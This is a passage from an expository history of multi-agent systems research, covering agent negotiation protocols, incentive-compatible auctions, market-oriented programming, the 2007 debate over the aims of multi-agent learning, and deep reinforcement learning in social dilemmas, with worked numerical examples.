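For example, Durfee and Lesser had tested how well their planning method coped with lost messages. Eithan Ephrati and Rosenschein worked on a similar planning problem, but they ignored lost messages and asked how well their method coped with insincere agents. Someone watching the two systems run might not be able to tell which tradition each came from.

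### Two couriers share their deliveries

Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin, working at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, developed a theory of bargaining between such agents and collected it in a 1994 book, *Rules of Encounter*. *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) introduced their standard example, in which two postmen may exchange letters before they set out. Each wants only to travel as short a distance as possible, and both must return to the post office.

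In an example with invented distances, Ana's and Ben's couriers start from the same depot, where three separate roads lead north, east and west. The round trips are 10, 4 and 5 km. Both couriers have parcels for the north. Ana's also has one for the east, and Ben's has one for the west. Working alone, Ana's courier drives 14 km and Ben's drives 15. One of them could make the northern trip for both, which would save 10 km in total, but they have to negotiate over who benefits.

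There are eight ways to divide the three trips. Five of them leave neither courier worse off than working alone.

| Ana's courier drives | Ben's courier drives | Ana saves | Ben saves | Product of savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | North, west | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| West | North, east | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| East, west | North | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| North | East, west | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| North, east | West | 0 | 10 | 0 |

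In the monotonic concession protocol, both couriers propose a deal at the same time. In each later round, each courier either repeats its proposal or makes one that is better for the other courier. They agree when one of them is offered at least as much as it asks for itself. If neither concedes in a round, negotiation ends and each drives its original route.

The protocol does not determine who should concede, so Zlotkin and Rosenschein used a rule that the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had proposed in 1930. Each courier divides what it would lose by accepting the other's proposal by what it would lose if negotiations failed. The result measures its willingness to risk failure. The courier with the lower number concedes just enough to make the other's number the lower one. If the numbers are equal, both concede.

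| Round | Ana's proposal (Ana saves, Ben saves) | Ben's proposal (Ana saves, Ben saves) | Ana's willingness | Ben's willingness | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 10/10 = 1 | 10/10 = 1 | Both |
| 2 | 9, 1 | 4, 6 | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 | Ana |
| 3 | 5, 5 | 4, 6 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 | Ben |
| 4 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | | | They agree |

In round 2, Ana's courier concedes because it has more to lose from failure, relative to what it would give up by accepting, than the other side does. The economist John Harsanyi had proved that two bargainers who follow Zeuthen's rule always end at the deal with the highest product of savings, which here is 25.

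The rule has a weakness in the last round. If both couriers are about to concede and one concession would be enough, each would rather let the other make it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein fixed this by having the couriers in that situation choose at random whether to concede, with probabilities calculated so that neither can gain by switching to another strategy. Sometimes, though, both refuse and they lose the deal.

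Endriss (2006), in *Bilateral Negotiation*, describes a much simpler protocol with similar results. Each side proposes one deal, and the deal with the higher product of utilities wins. He asks why anyone would agree to use it, since gradual concessions appeal partly because people already negotiate that way.

### Hidden parcels and invented parcels

So far each courier has known what the other must deliver. If they have to tell each other, a courier can gain by lying. Suppose Ben's courier hides its western parcel and claims to have deliveries only in the north. The best product now comes from sending Ana's courier north and Ben's east. Ben's courier then secretly makes the western trip too. It drives 9 km in all and saves 6 km instead of 5, while Ana's saves only 4.

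An agent can also gain by inventing a delivery. In an example from Endriss, two postal workers both have letters for a house 2 km away on one road and a house 1 km away on another. Both want the shorter trip. If they are honest, they toss a coin for it, and each saves 3 km on average. But one of them could claim to have another letter for an address far beyond the nearer house. The other will not agree to go that far, so the liar gets the shorter road, turns back at the first house and saves 4 km.

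Zlotkin and Rosenschein proposed a lottery called an all-or-nothing deal, in which one agent makes every declared delivery and the agents bargain over each one's chance of being chosen. If Ana's and Ben's couriers use such a deal, Ben's courier saves 5 km on average whether or not it hides the western parcel, because it always has to make the hidden trip itself. Inventing a letter becomes risky because the other agent may have to deliver it and will ask for it. A large enough fine would then deter agents from inventing letters.

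A liar might get around this by writing a letter on the spot. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call such a letter a decoy, and showed that decoys can still benefit the liar in some settings. They also proved that no lie helps under all-or-nothing deals if costs are concave, that is, if an extra job never adds more cost to a long list than to a shorter list contained in it. Deliveries satisfy this condition when the roads have no loops, but may not otherwise. The lottery can also delay the last parcel, because one courier does all the work while the other stays at the depot.

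### Paying another agent to help

The couriers can swap deliveries because both have some to swap. Sarit Kraus, of Bar-Ilan University in Israel, studied agents that have to offer something else. In the 1990s she argued that agents have reason to cooperate even if they share no goal, because one may be unable to do a task or another may do it more efficiently. She distinguished two ways to persuade a selfish agent to help, threats and rewards, and concentrated on rewards. She wanted contracts that would make the helper work well without close supervision, so that the agent paying for the work could do something else.

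Suppose Ana's agent hires Ben's agent to find an address worth 10 to Ana. A careful search costs Ben's agent 3 and succeeds 90% of the time, while a careless one costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If Ana's agent pays a flat fee of 4, Ben's agent searches carelessly and earns 3, and Ana's agent gains 1 on average. If Ana's agent instead pays 7 only for a correct address, Ben's agent earns an average of 0.9 × 7 − 3 = 3.3 from a careful search and 2.5 from a careless one, so it searches carefully. Ana's agent then gains 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average. Both agents are better off, even though each acts only in its own interest. The contract works only if Ana's agent can check the address.

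Bargaining is useful to benevolent agents too. Kraus's survey *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making* covers planning systems in which agents work on the same problem but negotiate because they have different constraints.

### Contracts priced by marginal cost

Smith's Contract Net had not specified how a node should decide what to bid. Sandholm (1993) based the decision on marginal cost, the amount that one more job adds to an agent's total cost. His system, TRACONET, allocated deliveries among transport companies' dispatch centres, each with its own lorries.

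Suppose Ana's centre would save 60 by giving up a delivery, and Ben's centre could add it to a nearby route for 15. Ana's centre announces the job with a maximum price of 60, Ben's centre bids 15, and together they save 45. Repeating such exchanges gradually improves everyone's routes without a central planner.

Deliveries affect each other's costs. If a lorry visits two neighbouring shops, removing one saves very little because the lorry must still go to the other, but removing both saves the whole trip. Sandholm therefore let centres offer deliveries in bundles. The time a computer needs to find the best routes also grows exponentially with the number of deliveries, so the centres had to estimate their costs and occasionally agreed to contracts that lost money. Sandholm pointed out that work in game theory had not accounted for the time such calculations take.

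In TRACONET, Ben's centre bids exactly what the job costs it, so Ana's centre keeps the whole saving of 45. A company that cared only about profit would bid more than its cost.

### An auction in which honesty pays

The economist William Vickrey had described a way round this in 1961. In a second-price auction for a job, the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid. Suppose three centres could do Ana's delivery for 15, 25 and 40. If all bid honestly, the first gets the job and receives 25.

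The winning centre cannot raise its payment by bidding more. With a bid of 20 it still receives 25, and with a bid of 30 it loses the job. Bidding below cost doesn't help either. If the second centre bid 10, it would win the job, receive 15 and make a loss of 10. Bidding its true cost is therefore each centre's best strategy whatever the others bid, and no centre needs to spend money predicting rivals' bids.

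The guarantee fails if the first centre bribes the second to stay out, which raises the price to 40. It also fails when centres bid for related jobs in separate auctions, because the cost of one job may depend on whether the centre wins another.

### Markets as programs

In *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems*, Wellman treated a planning problem as an artificial economy. A programmer defines the goods and the agents that produce or use them, and a system called WALRAS finds prices at which supply equals demand.

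Each good has its own auction. Agents tell it how much they would buy or sell at every price, assuming that other goods' prices stay the same. Suppose there are 10 hours of computer time, and at price p Ana's agent wants 12 − p hours and Ben's wants 8 − p. Total demand is 20 − 2p, which equals the 10 hours available when p is 5, so Ana's agent gets 7 hours and Ben's gets 3. When one price changes, agents revise their bids for related goods, and this continues until bids and prices stop changing. Agents don't have to reveal their plans to each other or know that the others exist.

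Under standard assumptions, no agent could then do better without another doing worse. Wellman's guarantee that prices would settle required that a rise in one good's price never reduce demand for the others. Goods that people use together may violate this condition, since more expensive lorries can reduce demand for drivers.

The theory also assumes that agents ignore their own effect on prices. This is realistic in a large market, and a programmer who builds all the agents can make them do it. The assumption is doubtful when there are only two buyers and they come from different companies. If Ana's agent claimed to want only 10 − p hours, the price would fall to 4 and the agent would get 6 hours. With the demand given above, its net benefit would rise from 24.5 to 30.

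### The Trading Agent Competition

Wellman and colleagues at the University of Michigan helped start the Trading Agent Competition in 2000 so that researchers could compare trading programs in the same market. In the original game, eight programs each arranged trips for eight imaginary clients, who had different preferred dates, hotels and entertainment. Each program had to buy flights, hotel rooms and tickets in separate auctions with different rules, and a flight was of little use without a room for the same nights. A program's score was its clients' satisfaction minus what it spent.

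The rules of the first competition gave programs little reason to bid for hotel rooms before the last moment, so prices carried little information until then. In 2001 the organisers made the hotel auctions close one at a time in an unpredictable order, so a program that waited to bid risked missing an auction.

Success depended heavily on predicting hotel prices. Wellman and several competitors later compared the predictions that programs had made in 2002. Michigan's entry had calculated the prices that would balance supply and demand, without any data from earlier games, and its predictions were as accurate as those of a program that had learned from such data. The method worked well even though travellers use flights and rooms together, and the theory does not guarantee that prices will settle in such cases. In a later version of the competition, programs bought parts, assembled computers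 and sold them.

### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

In 2007, Los Angeles airport police began using ARMOR, a program that helped them schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols. Milind Tambe, who had built the STEAM teamwork model, led the project at the University of Southern California, and Kraus was one of his collaborators. The police could not guard every place at once, and attackers could watch for patterns in their schedule.

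The researchers modelled this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before choosing. The police commit to probabilities rather than a fixed timetable. Suppose they have one patrol for two terminals, and would lose 6 from an attack on the busy terminal when it is unguarded and 3 from an attack on the quiet one when it is unguarded. An attack on a guarded terminal fails and causes no loss. If the patrol is always at the busy terminal, the attacker chooses the quiet one and the police lose 3. If it divides its time equally, the attacker chooses the busy one and the expected loss is again 3. If it spends two thirds of its time at the busy terminal, the expected loss falls to 2, whichever terminal is attacked. ARMOR did similar calculations for many more places and for several types of attacker, using values that the police supplied.

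The researchers calculated that three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six teams assigned to all locations with equal probability. This calculation relied on the same values and attacker model that ARMOR used to make the schedule. Police also found firearms in cars at the checkpoints, but there was no comparison to show how much the scheduling contributed, and nobody could count the attacks that the patrols deterred.

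ARMOR showed that police could use game theory in their daily work. But it provides little evidence about cooperation between agents with different owners, because the police and the attackers were opponents.

### Arguments for and against game theory

Game theory let researchers state exactly what each agent wants and knows, and then prove when an agent would gain by lying. Designers could use these results before building anything. If several companies planned to let their delivery programs trade jobs, they could check whether costs were concave and choose a protocol in which honesty was each program's best strategy. A new company could join later without anyone having to trust its programmers. In open systems, this is an advantage over the benevolence assumption, but only to the extent that the theory's assumptions hold.

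Zlotkin and Rosenschein explicitly assumed that each agent maximises its average gain, considers every negotiation in isolation, and can check whether the other agent has carried out its part. Treating negotiations in isolation leaves out reputation and the prospect of future trade. Sandholm's dispatch centres could not calculate their own costs exactly or always choose the best action.

Zeuthen's rule also requires each agent to know how the other values every deal. The couriers can work this out from a map and a list of parcels, but a program negotiating a salary would have to guess. Endriss notes that the assumption does not always suit multi-agent systems.

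Many games also have more than one equilibrium. Two delivery robots that meet in a corridor pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Both arrangements are stable, so the robots' designers cannot choose between them on stability alone, and two companies may choose differently.

People often solve such problems with social rules. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed giving agents social laws, much like traffic rules, so that they would not have to negotiate each time. Zlotkin and Rosenschein objected that agents would obey these laws only because their designers made them do so, and that a selfish agent might do better by breaking a law that everyone else obeyed. The objection is fair for a speed limit that nobody enforces, but much less so for keeping right in a corridor, where breaking the rule causes a collision. Les Gasser studied how groups of programs could develop and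 change their own conventions. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, whose own protocols required designers to settle the rules in advance, accepted that Gasser's approach might work best where interactions had little structure or kept changing.

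## The dispute over the purpose of multi-agent learning, 1994 to 2007

Rosenschein, Zlotkin and others who studied self-interested agents mostly worked out in advance how an agent should bargain or bid. During the 1990s, other AI researchers tried to have agents learn good strategies through trial and reward. They wrote many papers, and by 2002 a group at Stanford University was complaining that the purpose of the learning was often unclear.

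### Learning against a learner

Q-learning is a standard method for an agent that learns alone. For each action in each state, or situation, the agent keeps an estimate Q of how much reward it will collect from then on. After every action it adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γV(s′)]

Here the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The agent takes V(s′), the value of the new state, to be its highest estimate for any action there. The learning rate α determines how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ is the weight of the next step relative to the present one, like w in a repeated game. The estimates settle on the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action, α falls at a suitable pace, and the rules of the environment stay the same.

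The last condition fails when another agent is learning too. Suppose Ana's robot attacks on the left or the right in a ball game, while Ben's robot defends one side. The table gives the payoff to Ana's robot. Ben's robot loses the same amount.

| | Ben's robot defends left | Ben's robot defends right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's robot attacks left** | 0 | 12 |
| **Ana's robot attacks right** | 4 | 0 |

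While Ben's robot defends the left, Ana's robot learns to attack on the right. Ben's robot then learns to defend the right, which gives Ana's robot a reason to switch to the left. Ben's robot follows, and the cycle can go on indefinitely. Each robot keeps learning the best response to a strategy that the other is about to drop. In *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, Young (2007) calls this feedback an inescapable feature of learning among several agents.

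### Stochastic games and minimax-Q

The usual model for Q-learning could represent other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) replaced it with a model from game theory, the stochastic game, also called a Markov game. Littman recalls in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that he had wanted to apply reinforcement learning to a video game called sumo.

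A stochastic game has a set of agents and a set of states, and each state has its own payoff table. The agents choose actions at the same time, and their choices determine their rewards and the probability of each possible next state. A repeated game is a stochastic game with only one state, and the usual setting for Q-learning is a stochastic game with only one agent.

Littman's learning method, minimax-Q, is for two agents in pure conflict. It changes Q-learning in two ways. The agent keeps an estimate for each pair of actions, its own and its opponent's. It also values a state by the most it can guarantee itself there, on average, whatever the opponent does:

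V(s) = max over p of [min over b of Σₐ p(a)Q(s, a, b)]

Here p is the agent's own strategy, which gives a probability p(a) to each of its actions a, and b is the opponent's action.

Suppose the table above holds the current estimates for one state. If Ana's robot attacks on the left a quarter of the time, it averages 0.75 × 4 = 3 against a left defence and 0.25 × 12 = 3 against a right one. No other strategy guarantees as much, so the state is worth 3. Now suppose an earlier pair of actions led to this state with no immediate reward, and the robot's estimate for that pair was 2. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the new estimate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 3) = 2.07.

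Littman tried the method on a simple two-player game in which the best strategy is random, and found that it had advantages over ordinary Q-learning. He and Csaba Szepesvári later proved that its estimates converge to the correct values in any game of pure conflict, under the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates.

The method is cautious, however. If Ben's robot defended left every time, Ana's robot could earn 4 by always attacking on the right, but with minimax-Q it would still settle on the mixed strategy and earn 3.

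### Common goals and mixed motives

Agents with a common goal still have to coordinate their choices. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier studied this case in 1998, comparing ordinary Q-learners, which ignore the other agents, with joint-action learners, which estimate the value of each combination of actions and form beliefs about what the others will do. According to *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006), Claus and Boutilier conjectured but did not prove that both kinds reach an equilibrium if all the agents learn the same way and gradually stop experimenting.

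The equilibrium may also be bad. Suppose two robots get 10 each if they meet at the north gate, 4 each if they meet at the south gate, and nothing if they miss each other. Both usually go south and try the north gate only 5% of the time. A robot therefore averages 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 when it goes south and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 when it goes north. If each ignores the fact that the other is also learning, both learn that the south gate is better and keep going there.

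Junling Hu and Michael Wellman addressed games with mixed motives in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2003). Their agent learns values for every combination of actions and assumes that everyone will play a Nash equilibrium of the current estimates. It uses its own payoff in that equilibrium as the value of the state.

A game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, and agents that assume different equilibria learn inconsistent values. Hu and Wellman's proof of convergence therefore restricts the payoff tables that may arise during learning. Roughly, either every table must have an outcome that is best for all the agents, or every table must have an equilibrium in which each agent would gain if another deviated. Shoham and colleagues describe the games that qualify as only slightly more general than games of pure conflict and games with common payoffs, so the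 proof does not cover most mixed-motive situations.

Hu and Wellman tested the method in two grid games that broke the proof's conditions. Learning always converged in the first game, which had one set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which had three. Agents using the method were also more likely to reach a jointly optimal path than agents using ordinary Q-learning, and both agents did better if even one of them used it. Two small games are limited evidence, but they suggest that learning does not always need conditions as strict as the proof's.

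### Rationality and convergence

In 2001 Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University proposed two requirements for a learning method. Rationality means that if the other agents settle on fixed strategies, the learner settles on a best response to them. Convergence means that the learner eventually settles on a fixed strategy. Minimax-Q is not rational in the example of the foolish defender, and ordinary Q-learning does not converge when the two robots chase each other from side to side.

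Bowling and Veloso tried to meet both requirements with a rule they called "win or learn fast". An agent changes its strategy slowly while it is doing better than its equilibrium strategy would do against the same opponent, and quickly while it is doing worse. In practice an agent may not know the equilibrium, so it can use the average of its past strategies instead. When Ana's robot is winning, it changes slowly, which gives Ben's robot time to adapt. If both robots adjust their probabilities in small steps, their strategies spiral in towards the equilibrium instead of circling it. Bowling and Veloso proved convergence only for games with two players and two actions each.

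Shoham and colleagues believed this was the first formal criterion for success in the AI literature on multi-agent learning. They found it too weak in one respect, because the rationality requirement doesn't apply to opponents that never settle on a fixed strategy, and many never do. They also found it too strong, because an exact best response may be unattainable unless one limits the strategies the opponent can use.

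### If multi-agent learning is the answer

Shoham and colleagues had presented a first version of their article at a workshop in 2002. They observed that researchers usually took a learning rule, let two copies of it play each other, and asked whether play converged to a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. They found little explanation of why convergence should be the goal, and most results did not concern how much the agents earned.

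They used a small repeated game to show why this matters. In a story that fits their payoffs, Ana's agent sells jam to Ben's shop. It can pack the jars carefully, which adds more to its costs than the surcharge brings in, or quickly, which breaks some of them. Ben's agent decides how much to order. Ana's payoff is listed first.

| | Ben's agent orders little | Ben's agent orders a lot |
|---|---|---|
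| **Ana's agent packs carefully** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Ana's agent packs quickly** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Ana's agent earns 1 more by packing quickly than by packing carefully, whatever Ben's agent orders, and an ordinary Q-learner will discover this. Ben's agent then learns to order little, so Ana's agent gets 2 and Ben's gets 1. This outcome is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, so a researcher looking for convergence would count it as a success. But if Ana's agent packed carefully every time, Ben's would learn to order a lot, and they would get 3 and 2. Shoham and colleagues concluded that one cannot separate learning from teaching, since an agent's choices also affect what the others learn.

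They raised a similar objection to no-regret learning, a family of methods with an explicit standard of success. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by always taking one particular action, if the others had made the same moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation and 1.5 for defecting against a cooperator, two assistants that cooperate for 100 rounds earn 100 each. Either would have earned 150 by always defecting against the other's moves, so each has a regret of 50. The calculation leaves out the partner's retaliation. A no-regret learner therefore learns to defect, even though tit-for-tat could have kept cooperation going.

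Shoham and colleagues proposed that researchers say which of five agendas they were pursuing.

| Agenda | Question | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| **Computational** | Can learning serve as a way to calculate an equilibrium or another property of a game? | The procedure finds the answer, preferably quickly or with a simple program |
| **Descriptive** | How do people, animals or organisations learn around other learners? | The model agrees with their observed behaviour |
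| **Normative** | Which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another? | No agent would gain by changing its learning rule alone |
| **Prescriptive, cooperative** | How should agents with a common payoff learn? | The team earns a high payoff for the computing, messages and time it uses |
| **Prescriptive, non-cooperative** | How should one agent learn among others with their own interests? | The agent earns a high reward against a stated class of opponents |

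The cooperative agenda continues the 1980s work on machines that one designer controls. Equilibrium rarely matters there, because the agents cannot depart from their instructions. In the non-cooperative agenda, a designer works for one agent and does not control the others. Shoham and colleagues stated that convergence was not a goal in itself here either.

They did think learning could be a respectable way to compute an equilibrium, though seldom the fastest. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) similarly argued that most methods for stochastic games require so much coordination and calculation that they resemble ways of computing an equilibrium more than anything a self-interested agent would naturally do.

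Shoham's group worked mainly on the non-cooperative agenda. In *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007) let the designer choose a class of target opponents. A learner must do almost as well as possible against those opponents, earn nearly its guaranteed minimum against anyone else, and perform well against copies of itself. The criterion makes the assumptions about opponents explicit, but the designer still has to guess which opponents the agent will meet.

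### The economists' replies

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the article in a special issue in 2007, with replies from researchers in AI, economics and engineering. In *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning* (2007), Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, economists who had studied learning in games for years, conceded the main complaint. They agreed that there had been "a rush to equilibrium" and that it was pointless to analyse whether arbitrary rules converge. They argued that researchers should first have some reason to think a rule resembles real behaviour.

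Economists did not accept the normative agenda, which assumes that the players' learning rules are already in equilibrium. They mainly wanted to know when play would come to look like an equilibrium, and that assumption leaves out the explanation they were looking for.

They also limited the point about teaching to cases where the same two agents keep meeting, as in the jam example. If Ana's agent met a different buyer each day from a very large population, it would almost never meet the same buyer again, so it would have little reason to give up profit to teach anyone.

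Another disagreement concerned a rock-paper-scissors tournament in Toronto in 2005. The equilibrium strategy is to play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. The winner, out of 495 entrants, said he had read his competitors' minds, and Shoham and colleagues took this as a warning against relying on equilibrium in complex games. Fudenberg and Levine replied that someone would have won even if all 495 had thrown at random, so equilibrium should be judged by whether any strategy could have beaten the whole crowd on average rather than by how the winner played.

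H. Peyton Young, an economist at Oxford and Johns Hopkins, also agreed that learning is harder among several agents. He and Dean Foster had proved that perfectly rational players may never learn to predict each other if they are uncertain enough about each other's payoffs, so the players may never reach an equilibrium.

This leaves room for players that are slightly less than rational. In one method Young describes, an agent guesses at random how often its opponent takes each action, and plays a nearly best response to the guess. Now and then it tests the guess against a long run of the opponent's moves. If the guess differs from the observed play by more than a set tolerance, the agent guesses again. If all the agents use this method with long enough tests and a small enough tolerance, they play close to an equilibrium nearly all the time, in any game with a finite number of actions. However,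 random guessing may take a very long time, and the method does not favour equilibria that are good for the players.

Young also doubted that high reward could serve as the test of learning, because what counts as high depends on the other agents. A payoff of 2 is the best Ana's jam seller can get when Ben's agent orders little, but a poor result when Ben's agent orders a lot. Young therefore kept convergence to a Nash equilibrium as one possible criterion, but allowed that other kinds of equilibrium might suit some learners better.

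### The replies from AI

Gordon (2006), in *Agendas for Multi-Agent Learning*, wanted a stronger form of convergence. He imagined a couple who choose between opera and football every weekend. Each gets a payoff of 4 if they go together to their own favourite event, 3 if they go together to the other's favourite, and 0 if they go alone. Either can guarantee an average of about 1.7 by choosing at random with the right probabilities, and standard learning methods guarantee little more than that. If the couple took turns choosing the event and went together, each would average 3.5.

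Gordon argued that learners should reach an equilibrium where no other equilibrium would make one player better off without making another worse off. By this standard, learners fail if they miss joint gains, but how they divide those gains is a matter of bargaining. Of the goals in this debate, his comes closest to joint welfare. He admitted that existing methods achieved it only when all the agents used the same or very similar rules. The bargaining in these methods was also crude, since each agent in effect made one offer and held to it until the other gave in.

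Gordon accepted the five agendas and added two, modelling and design. Under modelling, researchers would study when an agent can safely ignore other agents or use a simplified model of them. Under design, they would change the situation to make learning easier, for example by letting agents exchange messages or sign binding contracts.

Tuomas Sandholm, who had built the delivery-trading system TRACONET, likewise kept most of the scheme. In *Perspectives on multiagent learning* (2007), he offered what he called a slight refinement and warned that people could still do senseless work within a sensible agenda. He thought that calculating an equilibrium directly was often more efficient than learning it, and that learning was more useful when the rules of the game were unknown or no direct method existed for that class of games.

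Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin welcomed the attempt to classify the field but objected to doing so in the language of game theory. The main example in Stone (2007), *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, is RoboCup's simulated soccer, in which each of the 22 players makes decisions ten times a second. One could in principle write this down as a game, but the methods of the time could not have found its equilibrium, and the exercise would do little to help anyone build a team. In Stone's own work, players learned particular skills (how to pass and where to pass) without an explicit model of what their opponents would do.

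Shoham and colleagues had already acknowledged that equilibrium analysis plays little part in many complex games, including most of the Trading Agent Competition, but they still framed nearly all their agendas in terms of games. Stone feared that this would marginalize research like his. Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, agreed with much of the article but found the field's central concerns rather narrow.

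Shoham and colleagues had written that there was no prior reason to expect single-agent learning methods to work among several agents. Stone also thought this statement was technically correct but somewhat misleading. He answered that there was no prior reason to rule these methods out either, and that they might make useful first attempts even where their assumptions fail. He left open how far learning could help in complex settings, and researchers took up that question again in the next decade with deep networks.

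## Deep reinforcement learning and social dilemmas, 2016 to 2020

Ordinary Q-learning keeps a separate estimate for every action in every situation, which is impractical when each situation is a screen of pixels. Deep reinforcement learning replaces these separate estimates with a neural network, a large adjustable formula that takes in the screen and gives an estimate for each action. Similar screens tend to produce similar estimates, so an agent can often act sensibly in situations it has never seen.

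The best-known results came from competitive games. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the best human Go players. Its successor AlphaZero taught itself to play Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi at a superhuman level. Other programs beat professionals at two-player poker, and DeepMind's AlphaStar did well against expert players of the video game StarCraft II.

### Why pure conflict came first

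In all of these games, one player's gain is the other's loss. Dafoe and colleagues explain why this makes them especially tractable. The strategy that guarantees a player the most against any opponent is also that player's part of a Nash equilibrium, and if a game is small enough to write out in full, a computer can find that strategy quickly. If there are several equilibria, the players don't have to agree on one, because each can follow a different one without losing anything. Go is far too large for an exact calculation, but a program can approach that strategy through self-play, or training against copies of itself.

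Self-play works less well when players must cooperate. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games in which a program moves left or right, and then a person does. In both games, the program chooses as if the person will play perfectly. In the purely competitive game, it picks the side that guarantees it a payoff of at least 3, and it gets 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it picks the side where perfect play would give both players 8, but if the person makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst result in the game.

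Two-player games of pure conflict give agents no opportunity to learn cooperation, and Dafoe and colleagues thought researchers focused too much on these games. They used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers on multi-agent problems, then counted how often different fields cited each kind. Work on pure conflict received around 10 to 15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, but only 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. They call the sorting a rough proxy. Even in machine learning, most of the citations went to other kinds of work, so the figures show a difference in emphasis.

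The larger gap was in research on mixed motives. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) observed in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* that most work on deep multi-agent learning dealt with either full cooperation or pure conflict, where progress is easier to evaluate.

### Apples and wolves

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent cooperates or defects with a single choice. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) pointed out that cooperation in real life usually takes many actions, and that people have to learn how to do it.

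They began with the usual conditions for a social dilemma between two players. Each must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, to being exploited, and to an even chance of exploiting or being exploited. Each must also have a reason to defect, which may be greed, if exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one, or fear, if defecting against a defector yields more than being exploited. The table gives one player's payoffs in three standard games.

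| Game | Both cooperate | Only the other defects | Only this player defects | Both defect | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chicken** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Greed |
| **Stag Hunt** | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Fear |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Both |

A sequential social dilemma is a multi-step game in which the long-run payoffs from cooperative and defecting policies meet the same conditions as the payoffs in a matrix-game social dilemma. Leibo and colleagues built two such games on a grid. Each agent saw only the area around it, learned with its own network, and treated the other agent as part of the environment. The researchers wanted to describe what such learners would do, which is the descriptive agenda in Shoham's scheme.

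In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and the apples grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn nothing directly, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out, trained the agents for 40 million steps, and measured how often they fired.

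Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer. To find out what kind of dilemma this was, Leibo and colleagues took aggressive policies from these harsher settings and peaceful policies from milder ones, played them against each other, and averaged the rewards. Most of the settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never did.

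In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, both receive a reward if the other is close enough, and this reward is larger than the one for a lone catch. Larger group rewards and a wider capture area led to more joint catches. Some wolves met first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. Depending on the settings, Wolfpack produced each of the three games in the table.

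More patient agents defected more in both games. Under grim trigger, patience supports cooperation because players fear later punishment. In Gathering, however, removing a rival takes time now and yields extra apples later, so patience favors defection.

Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. A payoff table can't show this effect because it leaves out how difficult each behaviour is. The result suggests that more capable agents will not necessarily cooperate more. However, the standard networks had only two layers of 32 units, so the result is weak evidence about much larger ones.

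Researchers then looked for ways to change the outcome. In 2018, Edward Hughes, Leibo and others reported that inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal rewards, improved cooperation in social dilemmas that unfold over time. DeepMind also collected many multi-agent games in a test suite, Melting Pot.

### Learning that anticipates the other agent's learning

Leibo's agents did not take into account that the other agent was learning too. Foerster and colleagues designed LOLA, a method in which an agent considers how its own behaviour will change what the other agent learns.

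Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the lists of numbers that define two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total rewards. An ordinary learner, which Foerster and colleagues call naive, repeatedly changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ fastest while treating θ₂ as fixed:

change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁

Here δ is the size of the step, and ∇₁ measures the effect of small changes in θ₁. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the reward it will get after the other agent has taken one naive learning step of size η. This adds a term:

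change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

In the new term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much the first agent would gain from changes in the second agent's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the first agent's policy affects the direction in which the second one learns.

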